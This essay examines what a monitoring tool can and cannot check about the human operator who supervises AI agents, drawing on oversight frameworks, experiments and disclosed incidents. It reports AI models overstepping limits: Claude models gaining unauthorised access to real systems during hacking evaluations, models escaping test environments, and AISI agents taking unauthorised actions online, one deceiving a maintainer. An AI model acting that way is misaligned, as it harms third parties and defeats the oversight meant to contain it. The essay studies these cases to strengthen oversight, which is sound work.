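# The human operator in AI supervision: what can and cannot be checked

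## The operator's place in an AI supervision system

Human supervision of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong or looks likely to. Organisations use it in medicine, recruitment, air traffic control and software development, and some laws require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for high-risk systems. People often supervise the AI through a monitoring tool, which is software that records what the AI does, scores it for risk, and flags or blocks whatever scores too high. The operator is the person who configures this tool, reads its output or decides how to respond to it. The tool, the operator and the rules that connect them make up a supervision system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI and employs or hires the operator.

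Whether to count the human operator as part of an AI supervision system is a choice. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw the same automated production line, with human quality control at its end, first as a machine process with a separate inspector and then as a single arrangement of people and machines. They argue that the choice matters because it can affect how managers run the line. If the operator is counted as part of a supervision system, any claim that the system works is partly a claim about the operator.

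The word "operator" has other meanings in writing on AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses it for companies and individuals that reach Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, typically to build products. According to the document, these operators often do not monitor conversations in real time, so an operator in this sense may be a firm where nobody is watching. Article 3 of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, applies the word to providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, uses it for a person with proper training to supervise the system and enough authority to override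 it. But several of the EDPS's own examples show that people can hold the job with little training or authority, so these are better treated as things to check than as part of the word's meaning.

### One day, 200 flags

Suppose a software company runs coding agents, AI programs that write code, run commands and change files with little human direction between steps. A monitoring tool scores each action before it takes effect. Every day it holds back 200 actions for one operator, who approves or blocks each one. Ten of the 200 are harmful and the other 190 only look suspicious, but nobody at the company knows how many are harmful or which ones.

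Before the tool flags anything, the operator configures it by choosing which kinds of action it looks for and the score above which it holds an action back. A higher threshold would shorten the queue of held actions, but some harmful actions might then run without anyone seeing them.

Suppose an agent clearing out old test data issues a command to delete a database table, and the tool flags it. The operator first has to notice, among many similar deletions on the screen, that this table holds live customer records. The operator then judges whether the agent made a mistake or the developer who assigned the task really wants the table gone, which may require looking up the task or asking. If the deletion is a mistake, the operator acts by pressing "block" before the command goes through, then reports it by writing down the reason and telling the engineers who maintain the agents that one of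 them confused test data with live data. Without the report, the agent may try the same thing again, even though the block protected the records this time. At 200 flags per eight-hour shift, the operator has two minutes and 24 seconds for each one, without a break.

The operator can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a harmful action that gets through, and a false alarm is a harmless one that the operator stops. Say the operator blocks 8 of the 10 harmful actions and 19 of the 190 harmless ones. That makes 2 misses and 19 false alarms, and the share of correct decisions is 179 out of 200, or 89.5 percent. A colleague who approved everything without reading it would be right 190 times out of 200, or 95 percent, and would let all ten harmful actions through. The overall score ranks the wrong person first because the base rate, the share of cases that are in fact harmful, is only 5 percent. (Among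 all the actions the agents take in a day, flagged or not, the base rate should be lower still if the tool is any good. Harmful actions that the tool never flags are misses too, though the operator had no chance to catch them.)

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can cause errors in both directions. If the tool prints a risk score beside each flag, an operator may start approving everything with a low score and blocking everything with a high one. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the bias is especially likely when a machine performs well, because it is then rational to turn one's attention to other tasks. If nothing bad follows for a while, the habit can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Expertise does not remove the bias. The EDPS describes an experiment,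 published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

Operators may also trust these flags too little, since 190 out of 200 are for something harmless. An operator who has learned to disbelieve the flags will approve quickly, and the resulting log may be hard to tell from that of a colleague who trusts low scores too much.

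### The layers around the operator

One person reading flags is rarely the whole of a supervision system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the other parts, using a framework developed from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The task layer contains the task itself, the AI system that does it or helps with it, any people who use that system, and the organisation's rules around the work. At the software company, this layer includes the coding agents, the developers who give them tasks and the procedures for changing code. The task layer sits inside an oversight layer, which also has a task (reducing risk), supporting technology, personnel and an organisation. The terms need some care because the paper mostly uses "operator" for someone who works with the AI in the task layer, and "overseer" for the person who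 reads the flags.

They then split the oversight layer into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, where the operator with 200 flags works, people monitor single outputs and can halt, change or override one before it does harm. In the systemic layer, people look at many cases together and change whatever produced them. For example, an engineer might see from a month of reports that the agents keep confusing test data with live data, and retrain or restrict them. In the compliance layer, people enforce regulations and contracts. An officer there might find that the deletions breach a customer agreement and order a fix.

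In every layer, the overseer works in a loop, monitoring, assessing risk, deciding, intervening, and then monitoring what the intervention changed. Noticing, judging and acting on a flag are all part of the real-time loop. Reporting carries information from one layer to another. Configuring is closer to systemic work, even when the same person does it between alerts. The framework allows for this because its layers contain roles, and one person can fill several.

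Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager uses the scores and also watches for bad ones, with the help of a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors. A technician tracks fairness measures across groups of applicants, and compliance officers assess whether the problems that reach them amount to unfairness. Writing out the example exposed a risk that responsibility would blur between two people who both had formal oversight duties. The four examples, which the co-authors wrote themselves, are decent evidence that the framework fits varied workplaces, but not that workplaces using it catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues also concede that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting agents.

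Their breakdown of how monitoring and intervention fail is the most useful part for checking an operator. They treat monitoring as signal detection, which means picking out evidence of trouble from a harmless background. It works only if the evidence reaches the person, who must then notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires someone with the permission, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. Suppose the operator approves the command that deletes the customer table. The alert may have left out the table's name. The operator may have overlooked the name, mistaken the table for a test table, lacked permission to block the command, or had only a button that would halt every agent in the company. A log of decisions would contain the same approval in each case.

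### What an operator needs

Sterz and colleagues ask what must be true of a person for their oversight to be effective. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can usually avert a risk reliably only if an available action would avert it and the person can carry out that action, knows that the risk is imminent and which action would help, and wants to help. They treat each of these requirements as a condition for effective oversight.

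Causal power is the ability to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only observe lacks it, and so does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. An option that is real but costly, like halting a whole production line, still counts. Formal authority does not guarantee real power, as a case described by the EDPS shows. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisors had the authority to override the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so.

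Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily complete, knowledge of the decision one faces: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. Some evidence ties it to causal power, at least in how people see their own position. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than overseers who had such a choice. This finding concerns how knowledgeable they felt, and they may have known just as much.

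Self-control, in this account, means that the person can choose any course of action open to them and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep or intoxication takes it away, and the job itself can too. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. An operator reviewing the 180th flag of the day could lose self-control in much the same way, without any fault of character.

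Overseers have fitting intentions when they want to reduce risk and give proper weight to the interests of users and others. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly does not. Intentions can also fail to fit without malice. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, many employees passed the notices without proper review, which the European Data Protection Supervisor attributes partly to performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and the psychology of work, argues that satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, but acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests or ill will from overseeing badly.

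Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, and that an effective overseer must also have fitting intentions. A saboteur at the approval screen can therefore be fully responsible but wholly ineffective. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions system call for different amounts. This is sensible as philosophy, but it makes the conditions hard to use as a test. If an operator acting in good faith lets a harmful deletion through, it is easy to conclude afterwards that they knew too little, but it would have been much harder to judge this beforehand.

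### Four things to find out

Checking an operator requires evidence of what they did, how well they perform, what state they are in, and what they intend. Gaube and colleagues' template for describing oversight staff has similar entries for abilities, authority, responsibility and intentions, but a deployer can fill it in from a job description without checking the actual operator. The operator's causal power, meaning their ability to change what the system does, depends partly on the equipment and the workplace, so an inspector can test some of it by trying the controls.

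The four matters differ in how directly anyone can observe them. In the customer table example, suppose the operator approved the deletion at 3:40 pm, four seconds after opening the alert. The approval is an act, so software can record it as it happens, but not the reason for it. Performance is a rate, such as 8 harmful actions caught out of 10, so estimating it takes many cases for which someone has independently established the right answer. The operator's state, meaning their attention, tiredness or stress, can change within minutes, and an observer can only infer it from signs. Approving in four seconds may be a sign of inattention, or of an experienced person recognising what looked like a familiar command.

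Intention is the hardest of the four to determine. The same approval could come from someone who misread the table's name, someone whose manager counts closed alerts, or someone who wanted the records gone. A person who means harm also has good reason to work carefully on ordinary days, so even a complete log and a high catch rate don't establish an operator's intention.

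## Why a monitoring tool cannot fully govern the person who runs it

A deployer worried about its operator could use the monitoring tool, which already holds back the agents' actions, to restrict what the operator does and record every decision. To govern the operator fully, the tool would have to ensure that they do the job properly without anyone else having to check. It can't, because someone has to set it up, it covers only what passes through it, a decision doesn't show how the operator reached it, and whoever fills these gaps may need checking too.

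### Who sets the threshold

A monitoring tool applies whatever settings the operator chooses, including any exemptions for particular accounts, and has no independent standard against which to check them.

Suppose the operator at the software company, tired of 200 flags a day, raises the threshold so that the tool holds back only 40 actions. The operator now has twelve minutes for each one, and the other 160 run immediately. If six of the ten harmful actions score above the new threshold and the operator judges all 40 flags correctly, the share of correct decisions rises from 89.5 percent to 100 percent. But the number of missed harmful actions also rises, from two to four, because four never reach the operator's screen. The tool's daily summary accurately shows 40 flags, 40 decisions and no backlog.

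The change could also have been a good one. If all ten harmful actions had scored above the new threshold, the operator could have caught ten instead of eight. The operator can't tell which happened from the 40 flags, because any missing harmful actions are among the 160 that the tool let through. Someone would have to check a sample of those, and a small sample might not include any harmful actions. If four of the 160 were harmful, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them 58 percent of the time.

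A setting at Anthropic hid its own effects in much the same way. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap that the company disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on the company's models. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges in that time, and reviewers received no flags, which is also what would have happened if every exchange had been harmless. Anthropic could investigate afterwards only because it still had the raw transcripts. It found no clearly concerning misuse.

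A deployer can limit the operator's control over the settings by locking the threshold, requiring two people to approve any change, and keeping a tamper-evident log, which reveals whether anyone has later deleted or altered an entry. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is's commentary on that report, lists two-party approval among Anthropic's controls on access to model weights, the files that make up a trained model. At the software company, a lock would stop the person burdened by the long queue from shortening it alone. But an administrator could still change the threshold, and the employer could tell the administrator to do so. An employer that is short of staff has its own reasons to prefer 40 flags to 200. The lock is still worth having, but it moves the final authority to another person.

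### What passes through the tool

The tool does not record a phone call in which the operator asks the developer whether a table holds test data, though that call may be the operator's most careful act of the day. It also does not record a manager telling the operator in person to stop blocking so much. Agents can also run outside the tool. ai.rud.is recounts a case in which nobody was logging or monitoring an Anthropic employee's agents, and the company learned of the problem only after one of them had deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

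A more serious case shows how much a safeguard depends on how people set it up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The test environments were supposed to have no internet connection, and the models were told that they had none. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its outside evaluation partner, the connection was open, and neither firm knew. Anthropic had also deliberately left off the filters and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, so that it could measure what the models could do without them. That is reasonable if the environment really is sealed. By Anthropic's account, carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the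 logs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April 2026. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment, and searched 141,006 test runs. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its wider work on monitoring had left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic later reported that the July search had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and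 found no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic later tested whether the missing safeguards would have worked, and concluded that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it had first reported. Anthropic was testing its own product with hindsight. If the result is right, though, it already had filters good enough to stop the incidents, but staff had switched them off because they trusted a seal that others had left open.

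In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It has since withdrawn that view and now holds that the models also behaved recklessly, though it still believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The case is good evidence that how people set up a safeguard determines what it covers, but it doesn't show that the set-up was the only problem.

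A deployer can close every route and then open only the ones it needs, so that forgotten routes stay shut. Anthropic now asks this of partners that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment should connect only to the model, and the partner should verify the configuration before every evaluation. This approach depends heavily on someone carrying out the verification, because in July both firms believed that the environment was already sealed. When either of two firms could make a check, each can easily leave it to the other. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight does not arise incidentally and that organisations must assign it to particular people.

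### The same click

Even when a decision passes through the tool, the operator may have clicked after reading carefully or without reading at all. The operator who blocked 8 harmful and 19 harmless actions approved the other 173 of the 200, or 86.5 percent, while the careless colleague approves everything unread. If a manager thinks either of them is equally likely to be on shift, seeing one approval should raise the manager's estimate that it is the careless colleague from 50 percent to only about 54 percent.

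The tool could detect this colleague from a full day of clicks, because the careful operator would almost never approve 200 actions in a row. But it could not detect someone who blocked 27 actions at random. That person would stop between one and two harmful actions on average, instead of eight, but would have the same totals of approvals and blocks as the careful operator. The tool could tell the two apart only if it could identify the ten harmful actions, in which case the company would hardly need an operator.

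The company could make the operator open the full command, wait 30 seconds and type a reason before deciding. These steps prevent the fastest careless approvals. Some operators will read the command because it is in front of them, but others will wait out the 30 seconds without reading it and type "looks fine".

Anthropic's follow-up describes how automated monitors flagged faults in some of the company's training environments, the tasks in which a model learns by earning rewards. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flawed environments as false positives, which left them in training longer than they should have been. Anthropic does not explain why the reviewers did this, and the dismissals alone don't show whether they were hurried, mistaken or distrustful of the monitor. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

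A more radical solution is to take the decision away from the operator. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, so an inattentive operator can't approve the action. This makes sense where the forbidden behaviour is clear and a mistaken stop does little harm. At the software company, blocking all 200 flagged actions would stop 190 harmless ones, and the tool has no information about whether the developer wants the table deleted. Planted cases, which are test items with a known right answer that the company mixes into real work, would supply some of the missing answers, but only for those items.

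### Who checks the checker

All these remedies rely on another person, such as the administrator who holds the key or the engineer who verifies the seal. That person could also be careless or dishonest, as could anyone appointed to watch them, so requiring a checker for every checker would create an endless series.

*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) gives a well-known answer to this problem. Leonid Hurwicz gave the lecture as a co-winner of that year's Nobel prize in economics, awarded for work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. His title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who suggested that guarding wives was useless because nobody could trust the guards.

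Hurwicz distinguishes the moves the rules allow from the moves people can actually make, which he calls the "true game". At the approval screen, the rules allow an operator to read a command and then approve or block it, but the operator can also approve it unread. In his account, enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them. An honest person at the top of the chain would help, but the rules can hold without one if each guardian has enough to lose by breaking them.

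Hurwicz describes several ways in which the chain of guardians can stop. Some enforcement needs no guard, like the devices in parking lots that slash the tyres of cars leaving by an unauthorised exit. Some guardians support the rules and have the power to discourage others from breaking them. He calls them "intervenors" and thinks they may be rare but do exist. Where officials are elected, voters can watch the people at the top and vote them out.

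Guardians can also watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3, so three people are enough. Hurwicz adds that this works only if being watched makes each person behave truthfully. At the software company, an engineer could check the operator's decisions, an auditor could check the engineer, and the operator could receive notice of every threshold change the auditor approves. But if all three answer to a manager who wants a short queue, each may keep quiet about the others.

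Guardians therefore need a reason to report what they see. Hurwicz gives the example of an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Every guardian in this chain profited from silence. Higher judicial officials broke it with a sting operation that advanced their careers and protected them from possible blame. A company can create similar incentives, for instance by protecting staff who report an unsafe threshold and holding responsible those who knew about it and said nothing.

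This answers the claim that the regress must be endless. It helps less in judging a particular company, because Hurwicz relies on examples and what he calls "casual empiricism", and he claims only that enforcement is sometimes possible. He cites Prohibition as a rule that was never effectively enforced. His answer is also mainly about guardians who are tempted to break the rules, and an incentive to report a problem doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed it. Anthropic and Irregular had good reason to report an open internet connection, but neither knew it was there.

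### Sawaf's case for an outside judge

In the preprint *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues that checks controlled by the organisation being checked cannot amount to governance, because governing requires a judge whose authority does not come from the party being judged. By the same reasoning, a football team that officiates its own match is not refereeing at all. The argument is about AI developers that govern their own models, not individual operators.

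Sawaf also argues that self-evaluation can be reliable if the evaluator is trivially independent of what it evaluates, as a thermostat is of a room, or if the two fail independently, but that neither condition holds when an AI system judges its own behaviour. Whatever corrupts the behaviour is therefore likely to corrupt the judgment too. Sawaf proposes a layer of judgment outside the developer's control, placed between the AI system and its users, that checks what passes in both directions in real time.

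The argument about error also applies well to operators. If an operator chooses the threshold and the company scores them only on the flags above it, the operator partly determines their own score. The score in the example could therefore reach 100 percent while the number of misses doubled.

The argument about what governance means is weaker because it leaves open how much harm self-checking prevents. Sawaf proposes a pass-or-fail test in which a framework must cope with every kind of threat, from bad answers given to one user to AI systems acting without permission. Sawaf accepts that safety engineering is valuable, but a supervision system that stops eight out of ten harmful actions would fail this test, as would one that stops none.

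The Anthropic case offers some support for both self-checking and outside scrutiny. The company's own search found three incidents, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. But the search began only after another company's disclosure, and the fourth incident came to light while staff were preparing files for an outside investigator. Outside scrutiny seems to have helped even before the investigator started work.

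Sawaf's proposal would leave gaps. The preprint offers no empirical test and defers the question of which bodies should run the outside layer until people accept the need for separation. But people would have to configure that layer too, and their work would also need checking. Sawaf also excludes AI systems that run only in isolated environments. Anthropic's tests were supposed to be isolated, so the layer would not formally have covered them. The tests also involved two separate organisations, and a misunderstanding between them left the connection open. The preprint makes a good case for including outsiders among the checkers, but it does not show that an outside layer would make further checking unnecessary.

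### What is left for the tool to do

A monitoring tool can enforce any step that the company can make a condition for proceeding. It can hold a deletion command until someone with the right permission has logged in, opened the alert and pressed a button. It can impose a minimum wait, or reject a new threshold until a second person approves it. These requirements apply only to actions that go through the tool, and only while the people who control its settings keep the requirements in place.

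The tool can only record other parts of the operator's conduct, such as which button they pressed, how long the alert was open, and what reason they gave. It can require an entry in the reason box, but it can't ensure that the entry is true.

A monitoring tool cannot check the operator's understanding or motives, or anything that people say and do away from the screen. It also cannot show that its own threshold, scope and exceptions suit the company's risks. In the customer table case, it can show that the table's name was on the operator's screen for four seconds, but not whether the operator read it.

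## What claims about a supervision system assume about its operator

A company that says its supervision system stops harmful actions is partly making a claim about the person who operates it. The company often knows much more about the tool than about the operator, because it can run the tool on old cases as many times as it likes.

### From flag to block

The chance that the system stops a harmful action is the product of four probabilities. Each one covers only the actions that made it through the step before, and the vertical bar means "given that":

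P(stopped) = P(flagged) × P(seen in time | flagged) × P(recognised | seen in time) × P(blocked | recognised)

Suppose the software company's tool now releases a held action after an hour if nobody has looked at it, so that the developers' work doesn't stall, and the four probabilities are 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.95. These figures are invented, and they describe a weaker operator than the one who blocked eight harmful actions out of ten. Of every 100 harmful actions, the tool flags 95. The operator looks at about 86 of those in time, recognises about 60 as harmful and blocks about 57. The system therefore stops about 57 percent of harmful actions, although three of the four probabilities are 0.90 or higher.

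A tool that flags 99 percent of harmful actions would raise the share stopped to only 59 percent, and even a perfect tool would raise it to just under 60. If the company instead raised recognition from 70 to 85 percent, perhaps through training or clearer alerts, the system would stop 69 percent.

The four figures also affect one another. The easiest way to flag more harmful actions is to lower the threshold, which also flags more harmless ones. If this doubled the queue to 400 flags a day, the operator would have 72 seconds for each. A drop in recognition from 70 to 67 percent would cancel the gain from flagging more harmful actions. If recognition fell to 60 percent, the system would stop only 51 percent of harmful actions, fewer than before the change.

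For the same reason, a company can't safely multiply figures measured in different settings. If a vendor measured flagging on its own test cases and a laboratory measured recognition in rested volunteers who saw 30 cases each, the product of the two figures wouldn't describe any real workplace.

### What each figure takes for granted

The EDPS lists twelve flawed assumptions about human oversight of automated decisions, and most of them bear on a particular step in this chain.

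The flagging figure holds only while the agents keep doing the kinds of things the company tested the tool on. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will stay within the conditions its designers expected, or that it will hand control to a person when something unusual happens. In 2016 a Tesla in autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, so it could not alert the driver, and the crash was fatal. A monitoring tool may likewise give a low score to a new kind of harmful command, and the operator will then not be alerted to it.

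The "seen in time" step depends on someone being ready to look. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators blamed her distraction but also found that Uber's design did too little to ensure she was supervising the car. A low figure at this step can therefore be the employer's fault as well as the operator's.

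Recognising harm involves the most assumptions about the operator. The operator has to know what counts as harmful, which organisations often fail to explain. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret the scores and sometimes followed them uncritically. The operator also has to judge independently of the tool, and explanations of its output may not help. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose significantly less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

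At the last step, an operator who knows that the action is harmful may still lack real power to stop it. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. Operators with formal power may hesitate because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to have been right. Some may not want to intervene. In an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre, professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

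According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), Article 14 of the AI Act expects overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, override or disregard those outputs when necessary, and intervene when needed. These abilities correspond closely to seeing, recognising and blocking. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, adds that hospitals must designate qualified people to supervise each high-risk system, with the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment had moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

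The list is a reasonable description of a competent operator, but it contains no success rates. Someone can have all of these abilities and still recognise only 70 percent of the harmful actions in front of them. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision point. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that does at least treat having time to assess the system's outputs as a condition of meaningful oversight.

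### One good catch

People sometimes catch what the software lets through. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test of AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge. Investigators found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

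In the most serious case, according to an AISI statement quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into approving malicious code. The maintainer spotted the code and refused it. A commentator quoted by SecurityBrief UK called this both the most reassuring and the most alarming fact in AISI's account, because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

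The commentator is right, but the incident is weak evidence about how often vigilance works. One refusal would be unsurprising whether maintainers catch 40 percent of such attempts or 90 percent. The last person who could refuse the code was the maintainer, an outsider with no role in supervising the test. AISI's one-hour figure also starts at discovery, so it measures how fast the staff responded and leaves out how long the agents had been active before anyone noticed.

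### When a person joins the AI

Estimating a rate takes experiments. Researchers have run many, mostly on people who receive advice from an AI system and then make the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

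The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by a medium to large margin (g = 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). A company that compares its operator with and without the tool may therefore report a real improvement even though the tool alone would have scored higher.

When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with another team's experiments, which used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 and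 the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, an operator's value depends on skill at the underlying work, such as knowing what a database command will do, and a company can't make up for a lack of that skill by telling the operator to be careful.

The average across all these experiments won't predict how a particular supervision system performs. The results varied enormously, and most of the variation was not due to chance. Studies also seemed more likely to be published if they showed the combination beating people alone, so the figure of 0.64 may be too high. Many of the experiments scored overall accuracy, which can favour a careless operator, as it did in the example of the 200 flags. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be worth including people if they reduce rare but very serious errors,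 even where the AI is more accurate on average.

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in the pooled results. This weakens the case for the "explainability dashboards" that the healthcare guide to the AI Act recommends to reduce automation bias. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a possible reason. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only 10 of the 74 had any conditions with such feedback.

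When people received explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the estimate is also consistent with no benefit. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, and none varied feedback experimentally, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Their interpretation is still plausible, because an operator can learn whether a tool's reasons are any good only by finding out when it was wrong. The operator at the software company seldom finds out. If a deletion goes wrong, someone may complain, but if the operator blocks a harmless action, it never runs and nobody learns that it was harmless.

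### Physicians and a failing AI

Most claims about human oversight concern what happens when the AI goes wrong, so the most relevant experiment is one in which it does. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. They told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy without warning. It was 90 percent accurate in the first ten cases, 60 percent in the second ten, 50 percent in the third ten, and wrong every time in the last ten. In those last ten cases, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning.

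Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half had to answer before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their own. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to stop people from simply adopting the AI's answer.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 90 percent in the first block and zero in the last, so the participants were doing some checking. Checking lowered their accuracy while the AI worked, but it let them get many cases right once the AI failed. From the second block on, though, they did worse with the AI than people did without it, because the AI led them away from answers they would have got right by themselves.

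Cognitive forcing, which had people answer before seeing the AI's answer, did not help. In the last block, these participants scored 52 percent, while those who saw the AI's answer straight away scored 65 percent, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Every AI recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the AI disagreed with the participants who answered first only when their first answer was correct. Anyone who then switched to the AI's answer replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

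After the experiment, 12.5 percent of participants reported noticing that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5 percent did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. In the group that answered first, people became less confident in their initial answers from block to block, although those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led people to doubt themselves rather than the system.

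The experiment was a simplified laboratory task in which participants had no patient in front of them and no other test results. Real faults may also come and go instead of growing steadily worse. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. But tiredness and time pressure on a ward would probably make detection harder, and the decline was far steeper than it would be with many real faults. The result is strong enough to reject the assumption that a qualified person will notice when a trusted system breaks.

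Schlicker and colleagues also propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. Their participants did not beat the AI in the first block and did worse than unassisted people in the others. A deployer that calls its oversight effective should say which standard it means, because a system can meet one and fail the other.

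### Separating the tool from the operator

Suppose the software company tries a new tool with one operator while a colleague keeps the old one, and the operator with the new tool recognises more harmful actions. The difference may come from the tool or from the operator, and more decisions from the same two people will not show which.

Adding a few more operators does not solve the problem. Suppose there are four, two of whom recognise 85 percent of harmful actions and two 55 percent, whatever tool they use. If the company picks two at random for the new tool and the others keep the old one, there is a one in six chance that both strong operators get the new tool, which then appears to add 30 percentage points. It is equally likely that both weak operators get it, and then it appears to lower recognition by the same amount.

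Statisticians measure this problem with the intraclass correlation, which shows how much more alike two decisions are when they come from the same person. At 0, the decisions are no more alike than decisions from different people. At 1, each person is either always right or always wrong, so a single decision reveals everything. If each operator makes m decisions and the correlation is ρ, the number of independent decisions that would carry the same information is

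effective decisions = total decisions ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

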